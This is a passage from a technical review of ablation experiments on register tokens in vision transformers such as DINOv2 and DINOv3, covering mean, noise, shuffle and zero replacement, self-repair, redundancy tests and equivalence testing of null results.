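| zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |

The shuffle scores make it possible to divide the damage from zeroing into its two parts. For classification with the small DINOv3,

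$$\underbrace{62.0 - 25.4}_{\text{zeroing: } 36.6} = \underbrace{(62.0 - 62.0)}_{\text{wrong content: } 0.0} + \underbrace{(62.0 - 25.4)}_{\text{implausible activation: } 36.6}$$

Replacing an image's registers with those of another image does not lower accuracy, so the whole loss from zeroing the registers comes from the zeros themselves. In the small DINOv2, the swap raises accuracy by 0.5 points, which is small enough to be sampling error.

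The larger models give the same picture:

| Register slots hold | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| their own values | 74.5 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| the mean | 74.5 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| noise | 74.3 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 72.6 | 83.4 |
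| another image's registers | 74.7 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| zeros | 55.2 | 36.8 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 64.1 | 59.6 |

(Parodi and colleagues write that the larger DINOv3 stays within 0.4 points on all tasks, but their own table has drops of 0.5 and 0.6 in correspondence.)

Correspondence is the only task on which the replacements may slightly reduce performance. Its score falls in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, while classification and segmentation scores rise more often than they fall. Each drop in the small models lies inside the confidence interval of the normal score. But the normal and altered networks saw the same image pairs, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than those intervals can. Parodi and colleagues report no such test for the replacements. The twelve comparisons also share their image pairs, so they aren't independent evidence. Even if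 the drop is real, it is small. In the small DINOv2, shuffling lowers the score by 0.6 points, compared with 4.8 for zeroing.

Parodi and colleagues conclude that performance depends on plausible register-like activations and not on their exact values for each image. They limit this conclusion to frozen features and leave open whether it holds after fine-tuning, in few-shot learning, or in image generation. They report no replacement scores for retrieval or for correspondence on real photographs, so the conclusion rests on three tasks.

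### An earlier test on four model sizes

Sun and colleagues had already run the mean replacement on DINOv2 two years earlier, in their work on massive activations. Parodi and colleagues don't cite it. Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers at the output of every layer with their means over 10,000 ImageNet training images, and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| Registers | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
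|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| fixed at their means | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

The largest change in either direction is 0.2 points. This extends the result to the two largest DINOv2 models, which Parodi and colleagues didn't test. The small model scores 81.9% here and 67.3% in their later experiment, probably because they trained their classifier on only 40 images per class.

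Sun and colleagues repeated the test on masked autoencoders (MAE), vision transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. MAE pretraining includes a dummy token, and in one version of the fine-tuned model the classifier uses only the average of the patch tokens. The dummy token then works as a single register. When they fixed it at its mean, accuracy stayed at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7% for three model sizes.

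The MAE result partly answers the question about fine-tuning. These networks had adapted all their weights to classification, so they could have learned to use the register's content, but they evidently didn't come to need it. However, the result covers only one register and one task, and the patches may be enough for ImageNet classification.

Sun and colleagues interpret registers as *learned biases*. Once register $r$ is fixed at its mean $\mu_r$, its key and value in each head are constants:

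$$k'_r = W_K\,\text{LN}(\mu_r), \qquad v'_r = W_V\,\text{LN}(\mu_r)$$

Any other token $i$ then receives

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \notin \text{registers}} A_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_{r \in \text{registers}} A_{ir}\,v'_r$$

This is the same as attention with a few extra learned keys and values, which Sun and colleagues built into GPT-2 to remove its massive activations.

A bias of this kind can still be useful because, although $v'_r$ is constant, its weight $A_{ir}$ depends on the query of token $i$ and therefore on the image. If $v'_r$ is close to zero, a token that gives the register half of its attention takes in half as much from the other tokens as it would without the register, while a token that gives it a tenth takes in nine tenths as much. A fixed register can thus regulate how much each token takes in without holding any information about the image.

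However, the registers of the small DINOv2 do vary with the image, since a probe can predict the class from three of them. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that registers learn values independent of the input. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that replacing the registers with constants doesn't reduce classification accuracy.

### Storage for global information

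The bias reading competes with the original account by Darcet and colleagues, who saw registers as places to "store, process and retrieve global information".

The probe scores in "Vision Transformers Need Registers" support the claim that the tokens store information. The comparison of models trained with and without registers shows that the extra slots are useful during training. In the DINOv2 ViT-L, adding registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and the segmentation score on the ADE20k dataset from 46.6% to 47.9%. Neither experiment tests whether the network retrieves the stored information, because neither changes what a register holds while the network is running.

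Replacing the registers tests whether [CLS] retrieves information from them, at least when a task needs that information. If [CLS] had to read the class from the registers, fixing them at their means would have lowered accuracy. The registers may therefore store information that doesn't matter to these tasks. A model trained with registers could benefit from spare storage or from a bias that keeps large activations out of the patches, so the gains from such training are compatible with either explanation.

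### Do large models depend on register content?

The best case for content comes from large models. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied what [CLS] takes in at the last attention step of DINOv2 models with registers. They split its attention output into two sums:

$$o = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{from patches}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{from registers}}$$

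They then set the attention to one type of token to zero and compared the resulting output with the normal one. Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two tables $X$ and $Y$, each with one row per image and with the average row subtracted:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ records how similar each pair of images is in the first table, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. A CKA of 1 means both tables have the same pattern of similarities.

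In the small and base models, the output from patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models got larger, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to normal than the output from patches alone. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image per class, and tested it on each partial output. It did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. They conclude that registers dominate the global representation in large models.

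This suggests that replacing a large model's registers would cause a large loss, yet Sun and colleagues measured a loss of 0.1 points in ViT-L and none in ViT-G. Both results can be right, for two reasons.

Lappe and Giese left the skip connection out of this comparison. The skip connection carries the existing [CLS] vector forward, and the last attention step only adds to it, so the vector may already contain the class before that step. Lappe and Giese found something similar in the giant DINOv2 without registers, where [CLS] one layer before the end was already very similar to its final value. If the same is true of the version with registers, the classifier can get the class from the existing [CLS] vector, whatever the registers contribute at the end.

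The other reason is that the output from registers can vary between images even if the registers don't. This output is a sum of values $v_j$ weighted by $a_j$, and the weights depend on the [CLS] query, which holds information about the image. The giant model has 24 heads and four registers, so 96 weights can change from image to image while every $v_j$ stays constant. A high CKA for the registers therefore shows that their output to [CLS] differs between images, but not whether the difference comes from the registers' content or from the attention weights.

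Repeating the CKA measurement with the registers fixed at their means would separate these two explanations. If the register output still matched the normal output, the match would come from the attention weights. If the match disappeared, it would have come from the registers' content, and the unchanged accuracy would mean that the classifier has another source for the class.

Lappe and Giese give a good reason not to dismiss the content of large registers. In the giant model, the register with the highest norm looks almost constant across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, because a few huge entries dominate the similarity. LayerNorm's learned scale $\gamma$ shrinks those entries before attention.

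An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a register has two entries fixed at 200 and −200, and 1,534 others that vary independently between images around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fixed entries contribute 80,000 to the squared length and the others about 96, so the cosine similarity between two images is

$$\frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 96} \approx 0.999$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.01 for the two large entries and 1 for the rest, the large entries contribute only 8 on the same scale, and the similarity falls to

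$$\frac{8}{8 + 96} \approx 0.08$$

The register that seemed constant now differs almost completely between images, so cosine similarity on the raw activation is poor evidence that a register is a bias. Sun and colleagues' replacement experiment avoids this weakness because it removes all the variation and measures the effect on accuracy.

### Registers without training

Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained without registers can use one added afterwards, with no further training. Parodi and colleagues also cite this result as a hint that a register's content may not matter.

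They first traced the outlier tokens to their source. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of one layer had consistently high activations on the outlier patches. Jiang and colleagues call these and similar neurons in earlier layers *register neurons*. To create a register at test time, they:

1. add an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros,
2. find each register neuron's highest activation over all tokens,
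3. copy that activation to the extra token,
4. set the neuron to zero on all other tokens.

The high norms then appear in the extra token and not in the image. On DINOv2 ViT-L, the resulting model does about as well as one trained with registers:

| DINOv2 ViT-L | ImageNet classification | ADE20k segmentation | Object discovery with LOST, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no registers | 86.3% | 48.2% | 32.2% |
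| four trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1% | 56.2% |
| one test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1% | 53.8% |

An untrained register still takes in information about the image through attention as it passes through the remaining blocks. Jiang and colleagues probed it and got 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a patch from the centre of the image. The table therefore shows that a register needs no training of its own, but it can't rule out that the register needs this information.

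An experiment in Jiang and colleagues' appendix comes much closer to answering that. They set the register neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero everywhere, so that no token acquired a high norm, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, fixed at the test-time register's average key and value over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

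The extra key and value were the same for every image, so they restored the 15.7 points without supplying any image-specific content. The measurement was also *zero-shot*, meaning the classifier was built from text descriptions of the classes and not trained on image features, so retraining can't have hidden the damage. This extends the bias reading to a model trained on images with text, although it concerns the role of outlier patches in that model rather than that of trained registers.

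Jiang and colleagues also merged the four trained registers of DINOv2 ViT-L into one. For each entry of the vector, they took the value with the largest magnitude among the four. The merged register's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to the usual combined contribution of all four. Jiang and colleagues suggest that holding large activations may be the registers' main role, but acknowledge that the remaining difference leaves room for other roles. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the registers' content matters, because the merged register comes from the same image as the four it replaces.

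### A conflicting result

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that mean replacement can do severe damage. They replaced the registers of the small DINOv2 with means, one after another, and compared the network's representations with the normal ones. Replacing one register lowered the cosine similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second dropped it abruptly to about 0.50. They conclude that the network can spare one register but not two.

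Parodi and colleagues used the same published model and got a very different result. When they fixed all four registers at their means after every block, the patch tokens kept an average cosine similarity of 0.959 to their normal values. Zeroing all four lowered it to 0.605. If the two measures are comparable, replacing two registers with means in Varma and colleagues' experiment did more damage than replacing four with zeros did in Parodi and colleagues'. Varma and colleagues don't specify which tokens they compared, so the measures may differ, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

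Varma and colleagues also don't specify whether they averaged each register over images, which is the standard method, or pooled all four registers into one average. Pooling would fit the pattern well, though this explanation is a hypothesis. Register R2 barely resembles the other three in this model, and it receives most of the attention that goes to registers: 16.1% of [CLS]'s attention in the last block, out of 17.9% for all four, according to *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*. A pooled mean would be a tolerable substitute for R1 but a very implausible one for R2, which was the second register replaced if they went in numerical order.

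Two quick tests would distinguish this from their explanation:

- Replace R2 alone. A pooled mean should cause the collapse by itself, while a network that can spare any one register should be unaffected.
- Replace R1 and R3 together. A network that can spare only one register should collapse, while a pooled mean should do much less harm.

Repeating both with each register's own mean would then show whether any of the damage remains.

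In their main experiment, Varma and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on the registers at layer 8. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each image, they computed the features, set some to zero, and put the rebuilt activation back into the network. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17% when they removed the five most active features and by 47.05% when they removed the five least active.

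That the two figures are nearly equal suggests that the damage has little to do with which features they removed. Let $\hat x$ be the SAE's reconstruction of the register $x$ with all features in place, and let $f_i$ and $d_i$ be the strength and direction of feature $i$. Removing a set $S$ of features changes the register by

$$x_{\text{ablated}} - x = \underbrace{(\hat x - x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} - \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i}_{\text{removed features}}$$

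Only the second term reflects the removal of the features. The first, which comes from reconstruction error, is large here because the reconstructions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original registers. Inserting them with every feature intact might already cause much of the damage. Varma and colleagues don't report that control, so the two terms can't be separated. Subtracting the removed features from the original activation would also avoid the problem, because it leaves out the reconstruction error.

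The choice of features adds to the difficulty, because the summary of their SAEs gives exactly six active features per token. If the "bottom five" come from those six, they share at least four features with the top five, and the two conditions are almost the same intervention. If they come from the whole dictionary, they were already inactive, so removing them changed nothing and the 47.05% reflects only reconstruction error.

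Removing five of six active features leaves little except the SAE's constant term, which is the same for all four registers, so the result may amount to another pooled average.

For comparison, Varma and colleagues removed features from outlier tokens, which lowered similarity by only 0.31%. They infer that register features are about 150 times as important. But they used the small DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues found no outliers, and counted as outliers the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, or about six of 256. They therefore compared four registers with about six fairly ordinary patches, and the network can lose a few patches without much harm.

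Varma and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the bias reading than you would expect from their headline number. After a strong disruption, they found the same five features most active whatever the image showed, and they attribute the collapse to the loss of a general stabilising function, not of particular image content. The disagreement is over whether an average register can perform that function. The evidence favours the view that it can, because Sun and colleagues and Parodi and colleagues independently found that each register's own mean is enough to preserve classification in this model, while Varma and colleagues did not measure task performance.

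### Do registers shield the patches from losing [CLS]?

Parodi and colleagues' claim that registers protect the patches from depending on [CLS] still rests on zeroing alone. Zeroing [CLS] lowers segmentation performance by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 without registers and by 0.7 points with them, and it has no effect on the small DINOv3. In the larger models, the drop is 25.9 points without registers and at most 0.6 with them. On real photographs, correspondence falls by 22.9 points in the small model without registers and changes by half a point or less in the others.

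The contrast is large and consistent, but Parodi and colleagues report no replacement control for it. Their significance test for segmentation lists a difference of 10.7 points between the models, not the 36.4 that these scores give. The test works on individual outcomes, so it probably compares the share of correctly labelled patches, while the segmentation score weights rare and common classes equally.

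Their main finding suggests another explanation. In DINOv2 without registers, the patches give between 20% and 36% of their attention to [CLS] throughout the network, so [CLS] could be serving as the bias that registers provide in the other models. Lappe and Giese similarly describe [CLS] as a kind of register. Zeroing it would then disrupt the patches as zeroing registers does, even if the patches did not depend on any image information in [CLS]. In the models with registers, the registers provide this bias instead, so zeroing [CLS] does little harm.

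Replacing [CLS] with its mean in the small DINOv2 without registers, then measuring segmentation, would decide between the two explanations. If the score stayed near the normal 70.8%, that would mean the patches need a plausible vector in the [CLS] slot but not its content. The registers would then be relieving [CLS] of its role as a bias, not protecting the patches from a dependence on its content. If the score fell to near the 33.7% that zeroing gives, that would support a dependence on content, though a shuffle would be a useful second check because the average [CLS] might itself be implausible.

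The test would require little compute and little new code. Parodi and colleagues ran all their experiments in 12 to 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and they already have the code that replaces [CLS] with its mean.

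## Checking whether "no drop" means "no dependence"

Replacing the registers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 hardly changes any task score, which suggests that the tasks don't need the image information in them. But a score can also stay flat because the replacement barely altered the network, because the same information exists elsewhere, or because the test is too small to detect the loss.

### Did the replacement change anything?

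Parodi and colleagues compared the patch tokens of the small models after each replacement with the same tokens in the unmodified network. These are the cosine similarities at the last layer:

| Register slots hold | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| the mean | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| noise | 0.955 | 0.998 |
| another image's registers | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| zeros | 0.605 | 0.584 |

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length apart. Shuffling therefore moves a DINOv2 patch by about 31% of its length and a DINOv3 patch by about 6%, while zeros move a DINOv3 patch by about 91%. Parodi and colleagues' conclusion that the replacements "genuinely alter internal representations" is fair for DINOv2 but overstates the change in DINOv3.

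Whether 6% is a small change depends on how much the patches of an image differ from one another. Parodi and colleagues also measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which an image's patches spread. Its median is 8.7 in the small DINOv2 with registers and 4.0 in the small DINOv3. If DINOv3's patches share one large component, that component would keep the cosine near 1 even when the parts that distinguish the patches change a lot. The average cosine between different patches of the same image would be a useful reference. A cosine of 0.998 would indicate a noticeable change if that average were 0.99, but a negligible one if it were 0.5.

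The patch cosine is relevant to segmentation and correspondence, which use the patch tokens. Classification uses [CLS], for which Parodi and colleagues report no cosine. Anyone repeating the experiment should measure the cosine for the tokens that each task's readout uses.

A patch cosine near 1 can also mean either that the replacement hardly changed the registers or that it changed them a lot with little effect on the patches. To tell which, the experimenter has to measure how much the registers changed.

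### How much of a register varies between images

Split a register into its average $\mu$ and the image's deviation $\delta$, as before. The *image-specific share* of its energy (squared length) is

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2}$$

The share $s$ is 0 for a register that is the same for every image and 1 for a register whose average over images is zero. If a register's length varies little, the typical cosine similarity between its activations for two unrelated images is about $1 - s$.

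Suppose $\|\mu\|^2 = 990$ and $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = 10$, so $s$ is 1%. Mean-substitution then moves the register by an expected squared distance of 10, noise and shuffling by 20, and zeroing by 1,000. The first three replacements are all close to $\mu$, which makes them almost the same intervention, so null results from all three provide little more evidence than a null result from one.

A small share of image-specific content doesn't invalidate the null result, because mean-substitution still deletes all of that content. But it makes the result less surprising, since the register had little image-specific content to lose.

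Neither Parodi and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report this share for registers. The closest published figure is Lappe and Giese's cosine similarity of 0.9989 for the highest-norm register of the giant DINOv2, which implies a share of about 0.1%. Since a few huge entries dominate that figure, the share should also be computed on LayerNorm's output. The raw share can be computed from data already recorded in the calibration run for noise-substitution, because $\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared standard deviations of the entries.

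The patch cosines are another reason not to count mean-substitution, noise and shuffling as three separate confirmations. Noise and shuffling move a register twice as far as mean-substitution does, in squared distance. If the patches responded in proportion, $1 - c$ would also double, from 0.041 to about 0.082 in DINOv2. It rises only to 0.045 for noise and 0.048 for shuffling. A likely reason is that Parodi and colleagues drew new noise and new donors at every layer, so the inserted deviations partly cancelled out. Their shuffling may therefore have been only slightly harsher than their mean-substitution.

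### Treating a replacement as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe zero-, mean- and resample ablation as different doses of the same intervention. They worked with language models that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a counterpart of the opposite class. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's activations for the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be the counterpart's activation minus the original's. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives a dose of

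$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite class.

Suppose a neuron is at 11 for a true statement and 9 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 10 gives both statements a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives the true statement a dose of −10 and the false one a dose of +10, because 0 is far beyond the normal value for "false". Setting a neuron to zero can therefore act as an extreme version of one class's signal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this dose depends on the data rather than the experimenter's choice, and that it differs from pair to pair.

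For registers, the experimenter could choose the dose by moving each register part of the way towards a donor's, or beyond it:

$$\tilde r = r(x) + k\,[r(x') - r(x)]$$

The usual shuffle has $k = 1$. If accuracy holds at $k = 4$, the later blocks are barely sensitive to the differences between images. If accuracy starts to fall just above $k = 1$, the null result holds only narrowly. A drop above $k = 1$ isn't evidence that the task needs the content, because these values may lie outside the normal range.

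### Two copies of the same information

Even a strong replacement may do no harm if the network has another copy of what it removed. Let $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, in equal numbers. Two tokens hold copies $c_1 = c_2 = y$, and the readout adds them:

$$s = c_1 + c_2$$

It answers "cat" when $s$ is positive, "dog" when $s$ is negative, and picks at random when $s$ is 0. Now replace only $c_1$.

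The ablated copy has mean 0, so mean-substitution leaves $s = y$ and accuracy stays at 100%. Replacing it with noise of the same variance gives $s = y + \varepsilon$, which has the right sign 84% of the time. With shuffling, half of the donors belong to the same class and cause no error. The other half cancel the intact copy, which leaves $s = 0$ and a random choice that is right half the time, so accuracy is 75%.

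Halving the weight on the replaced copy changes the results:

| $c_1$ replaced by | $s = c_1 + c_2$ | $s = \tfrac{1}{2}c_1 + c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| its mean | 100% | 100% |
| noise | 84% | 98% |
| another image's value | 75% | 100% |

With equal weights, the task depends on $c_1$ because changing its content can cause errors, but it doesn't need $c_1$ because replacing it with its mean causes none. With half weight, even the wrong class code causes no errors, although the readout still uses it. A null result therefore shows that the task doesn't need the content, but the readout may still use it.

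Accuracy doesn't reflect this use, but the *margin*, which measures how strongly the score favors the right answer, can. In the half-weight case, the margin $y \cdot s$ is normally 1.5. After shuffling, it is 1.5 for half of the images and 0.5 for the rest, so the average margin falls by a third while accuracy stays at 100%.

In a register experiment, the equivalent check is whether shuffling raises the score of the *donor's* class. A rise would show that class information from the register reaches the readout, even if it never changes the top answer. The check requires one donor per image throughout and a classifier trained on normal activations. Parodi and colleagues report classification accuracies but neither of these finer measures.

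### Self-repair in language models

Some parts of language models matter only once other parts are gone. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the right name, whose margin over the wrong one is normally 2.57. Ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

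*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same thing across whole layers. The researchers gave 1,209 factual prompts to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, and replaced one layer's output with its output for other prompts. They compared the layer's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with the later layers' response. Around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause here.

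McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a weak ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant. The warning also applies when activations are replaced, because they found self-repair when the replacements were activations from real prompts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

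$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where the logit is the score of the correct next word. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next.

They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. Removing a head's output often shortens the running total, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of the words they examined when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zeros. Something similar could happen in a vision transformer if replacing the registers shortened the [CLS] vector.

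Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They argue that some later components always push against an earlier one, and that the push weakens when the earlier signal does. They call these components *counterweights*. Within the normal range of doses, they found that a component's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

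Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked in these experiments. The models, tasks and interventions differ from Rushing and Nanda's, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) supports a mixed account, since two heads that suppress repeated words explain 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2-small's name task.

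Self-repair can occur without a hidden copy of the lost information. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever that component adds. Removing the component lowers the margin by 1.5 instead of 3, although the counterweight holds no copy. The real effect of removing the component is still 1.5. Self-repair therefore hides how much a component contributes in the intact network, but it doesn't invalidate a measured loss of zero as evidence that the task doesn't need that component.

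### Redundancy in vision models

There is less evidence for vision models. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studied the MLP neurons in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32. When they replaced the neurons' activations with mean values and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the neurons' contribution to the output through later attention heads and held everything else fixed, accuracy was 29.6%.

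Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair and say that many neurons encode the same concept. The gap is consistent with that explanation, but the two ablations remove different things, and comparing them doesn't identify any backup components.

Whole blocks can be redundant too. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that removing any one block except the first from a trained vision transformer does not substantially lower accuracy, and that accuracy falls gradually as more blocks are removed. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed eight of the 40 blocks in the giant DINOv2, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. Both results make it plausible that a DINO model could do without one source of class information, though neither shows that the remaining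 blocks actively compensate.

### Replacing suspected copies together

The direct test for redundancy is *joint ablation*. The experimenter replaces each suspected copy alone, then replaces both together. If $D$ is the loss from an intervention, the extra damage from combining $A$ and $B$ is

$$I = D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

In the two-copy example, replacing either copy alone with its mean doesn't lower the readout's accuracy, but replacing both lowers it to chance (50%), so $I$ is 50 points.

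Testing components one at a time can miss most of an effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that ablating a group of attention heads changed some answers in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, where the group had 21 heads, 85.5% of these answers stayed the same whichever single head was ablated. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating a single head still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which often would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

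Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers together, so copies shared among the registers can't explain their null result. The remaining suspects are [CLS] and the patches. Replacing [CLS] after the last block would make classification fail automatically, so the patches are the easier place to start:

1. Replace the registers with their means and record the loss.
2. Replace a share of the patches with those of another image, say 25%, and record the loss with the normal registers in place.
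3. Do both and calculate $I$.
4. Repeat with other shares, and use several random choices of patches.

A positive $I$ would suggest, but wouldn't prove, that the registers supply something once patch information becomes scarce. Accuracy responds unevenly to disturbances, so two that are harmless on their own can together push the wrong class ahead. The margin is again a better measure than accuracy. The experimenter can also repeat the test with a different set of tokens in place of the registers, chosen to cause about the same loss and disturbance when ablated alone, and see whether $I$ is still positive.

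Gong and colleagues used a control of this kind. Their method ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the three main heads are removed. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the signal came from which heads they removed rather than how much they disrupted the model.

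One can also replace both copies, then restore one. In the two-copy example, restoring either copy raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how restoring activations finds all of the parallel components, while corrupting them one at a time finds only the output.

Failing to find a backup is weaker evidence than finding one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the components found to process whether something is alive, then repeating the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing in any of the four models, but according to the accompanying discussion, it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Class information in a vision transformer may well be similarly spread over all the patches.

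### How precise is a null result?

Suppose that a classifier is right on 62% of 10,000 test images. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000}} \approx \pm 0.95 \text{ points}$$

A comparison can be more precise than this because the normal and altered networks see the same images. Only images on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let $b$ images go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, out of $n$. The standard error of the difference is

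$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 200 images change from correct to incorrect and 200 change the other way, together 4% of the total, the difference in accuracy is 0 with an interval of about ±0.4 points. The number of changed images is also worth reporting because accuracy alone would not show that the replacement altered the outcome for 400 images.

Parodi and colleagues don't report these numbers for the replacements. They do give intervals for the classification losses from zeroing, about ±1.8 points for the small DINOv3 and ±2.0 for the small DINOv2. These are wider than expected, since 10,000 images should give about ±1.3 even if the two accuracies are treated as unrelated. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results, may have used fewer images. The released code should show whether it did, which matters because the number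 of images limits how precise the null results can be.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. With few images, even a large difference may not be surprising. Suppose that a replacement lowers accuracy by 5 points on 100 images, with 8 going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 1. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the replacement is harmless.

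Parodi and colleagues make a version of this mistake when they compare model sizes. Zeroing DINOv3's registers lowers performance by 36.6 points in ViT-S and 36.5 in ViT-B, and they write that a test with $p = 0.80$ "confirms register dependence is consistent" across the two. The losses are similar, but the $p$-value doesn't show that. If we treat their two intervals as independent, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 2.5 points in either direction.

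An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin $M$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least $M$ in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-M$ and $+M$:

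$$-M < d - 1.645\,\text{SE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < M$$

where $d$ is the measured difference. If only harm matters, the first condition is enough.

Viespoli and Nanni ran both difference and equivalence tests when they pruned vision transformers. Across 12 datasets, they concluded that moderate pruning kept the accuracy of DINOv2 and SwinV2 within 2 points of the original. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tolerance to define a faithful circuit as a subset of a model's connections that preserves its performance to within a chosen $\epsilon$.

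### Testing the claim of "within about 1 point"

Parodi and colleagues summarise their replacement results as staying within about 1 percentage point of normal. This is true of the measured scores, but the team ran no equivalence test and doesn't mention setting a margin beforehand. The same results can still show what such a test would need.

For classification, the largest loss is 0.3 points and the largest gain is 0.5, both in the small DINOv2. With 10,000 test images and a margin of 1 point, the loss would pass an equivalence test if fewer than about 18% of predictions changed between right and wrong, and the gain would pass if fewer than about 9% did. Classification may well pass, but these limits account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. If Parodi and colleagues retrained the classifier for each condition, randomness in training adds more uncertainty.

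Correspondence probably wouldn't pass everywhere. In the larger DINOv2, two replacements lower it by 0.8 points, only 0.2 points short of the margin, so passing would require a standard error below 0.12 points. The published interval for a single correspondence score in the small DINOv2 implies a standard error of about 0.4 points, which pairing would have to cut by more than two thirds.

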